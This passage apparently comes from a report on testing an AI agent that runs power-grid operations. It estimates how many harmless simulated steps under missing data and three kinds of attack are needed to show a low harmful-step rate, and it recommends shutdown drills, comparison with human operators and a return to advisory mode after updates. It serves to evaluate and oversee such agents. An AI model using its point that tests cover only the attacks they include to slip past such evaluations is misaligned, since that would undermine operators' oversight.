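The test also has to be large. If an agent takes n independent steps without a harmful one, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful steps is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 1.7% threshold for an ordinary step therefore takes about 180 harmless steps. Combining three levels of missing data with three kinds of attack gives nine conditions, each needing its own 180 steps, for a total of about 1,620. For steps where a mistake would affect ten times as many customers, the total is about 16,200. Only simulation can supply that many, and because steps within one simulated blackout aren't fully independent, even more are needed. The result would still cover only attacks like those in the test.

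Simulation can't replace physical exercises. MIT News describes drills in which US military bases cut their own power and found that what happened differed from what leaders expected. A utility could similarly cut power to the agent's computer and disconnect it from the network, while operators continue the exercise without it. The utility should also test human operators with the same false and missing data it gives the agent, because an agent that fails 2% of the time may still do better than the people it would replace. After a software update, the agent should go back to only giving advice until the new version has passed the same tests.
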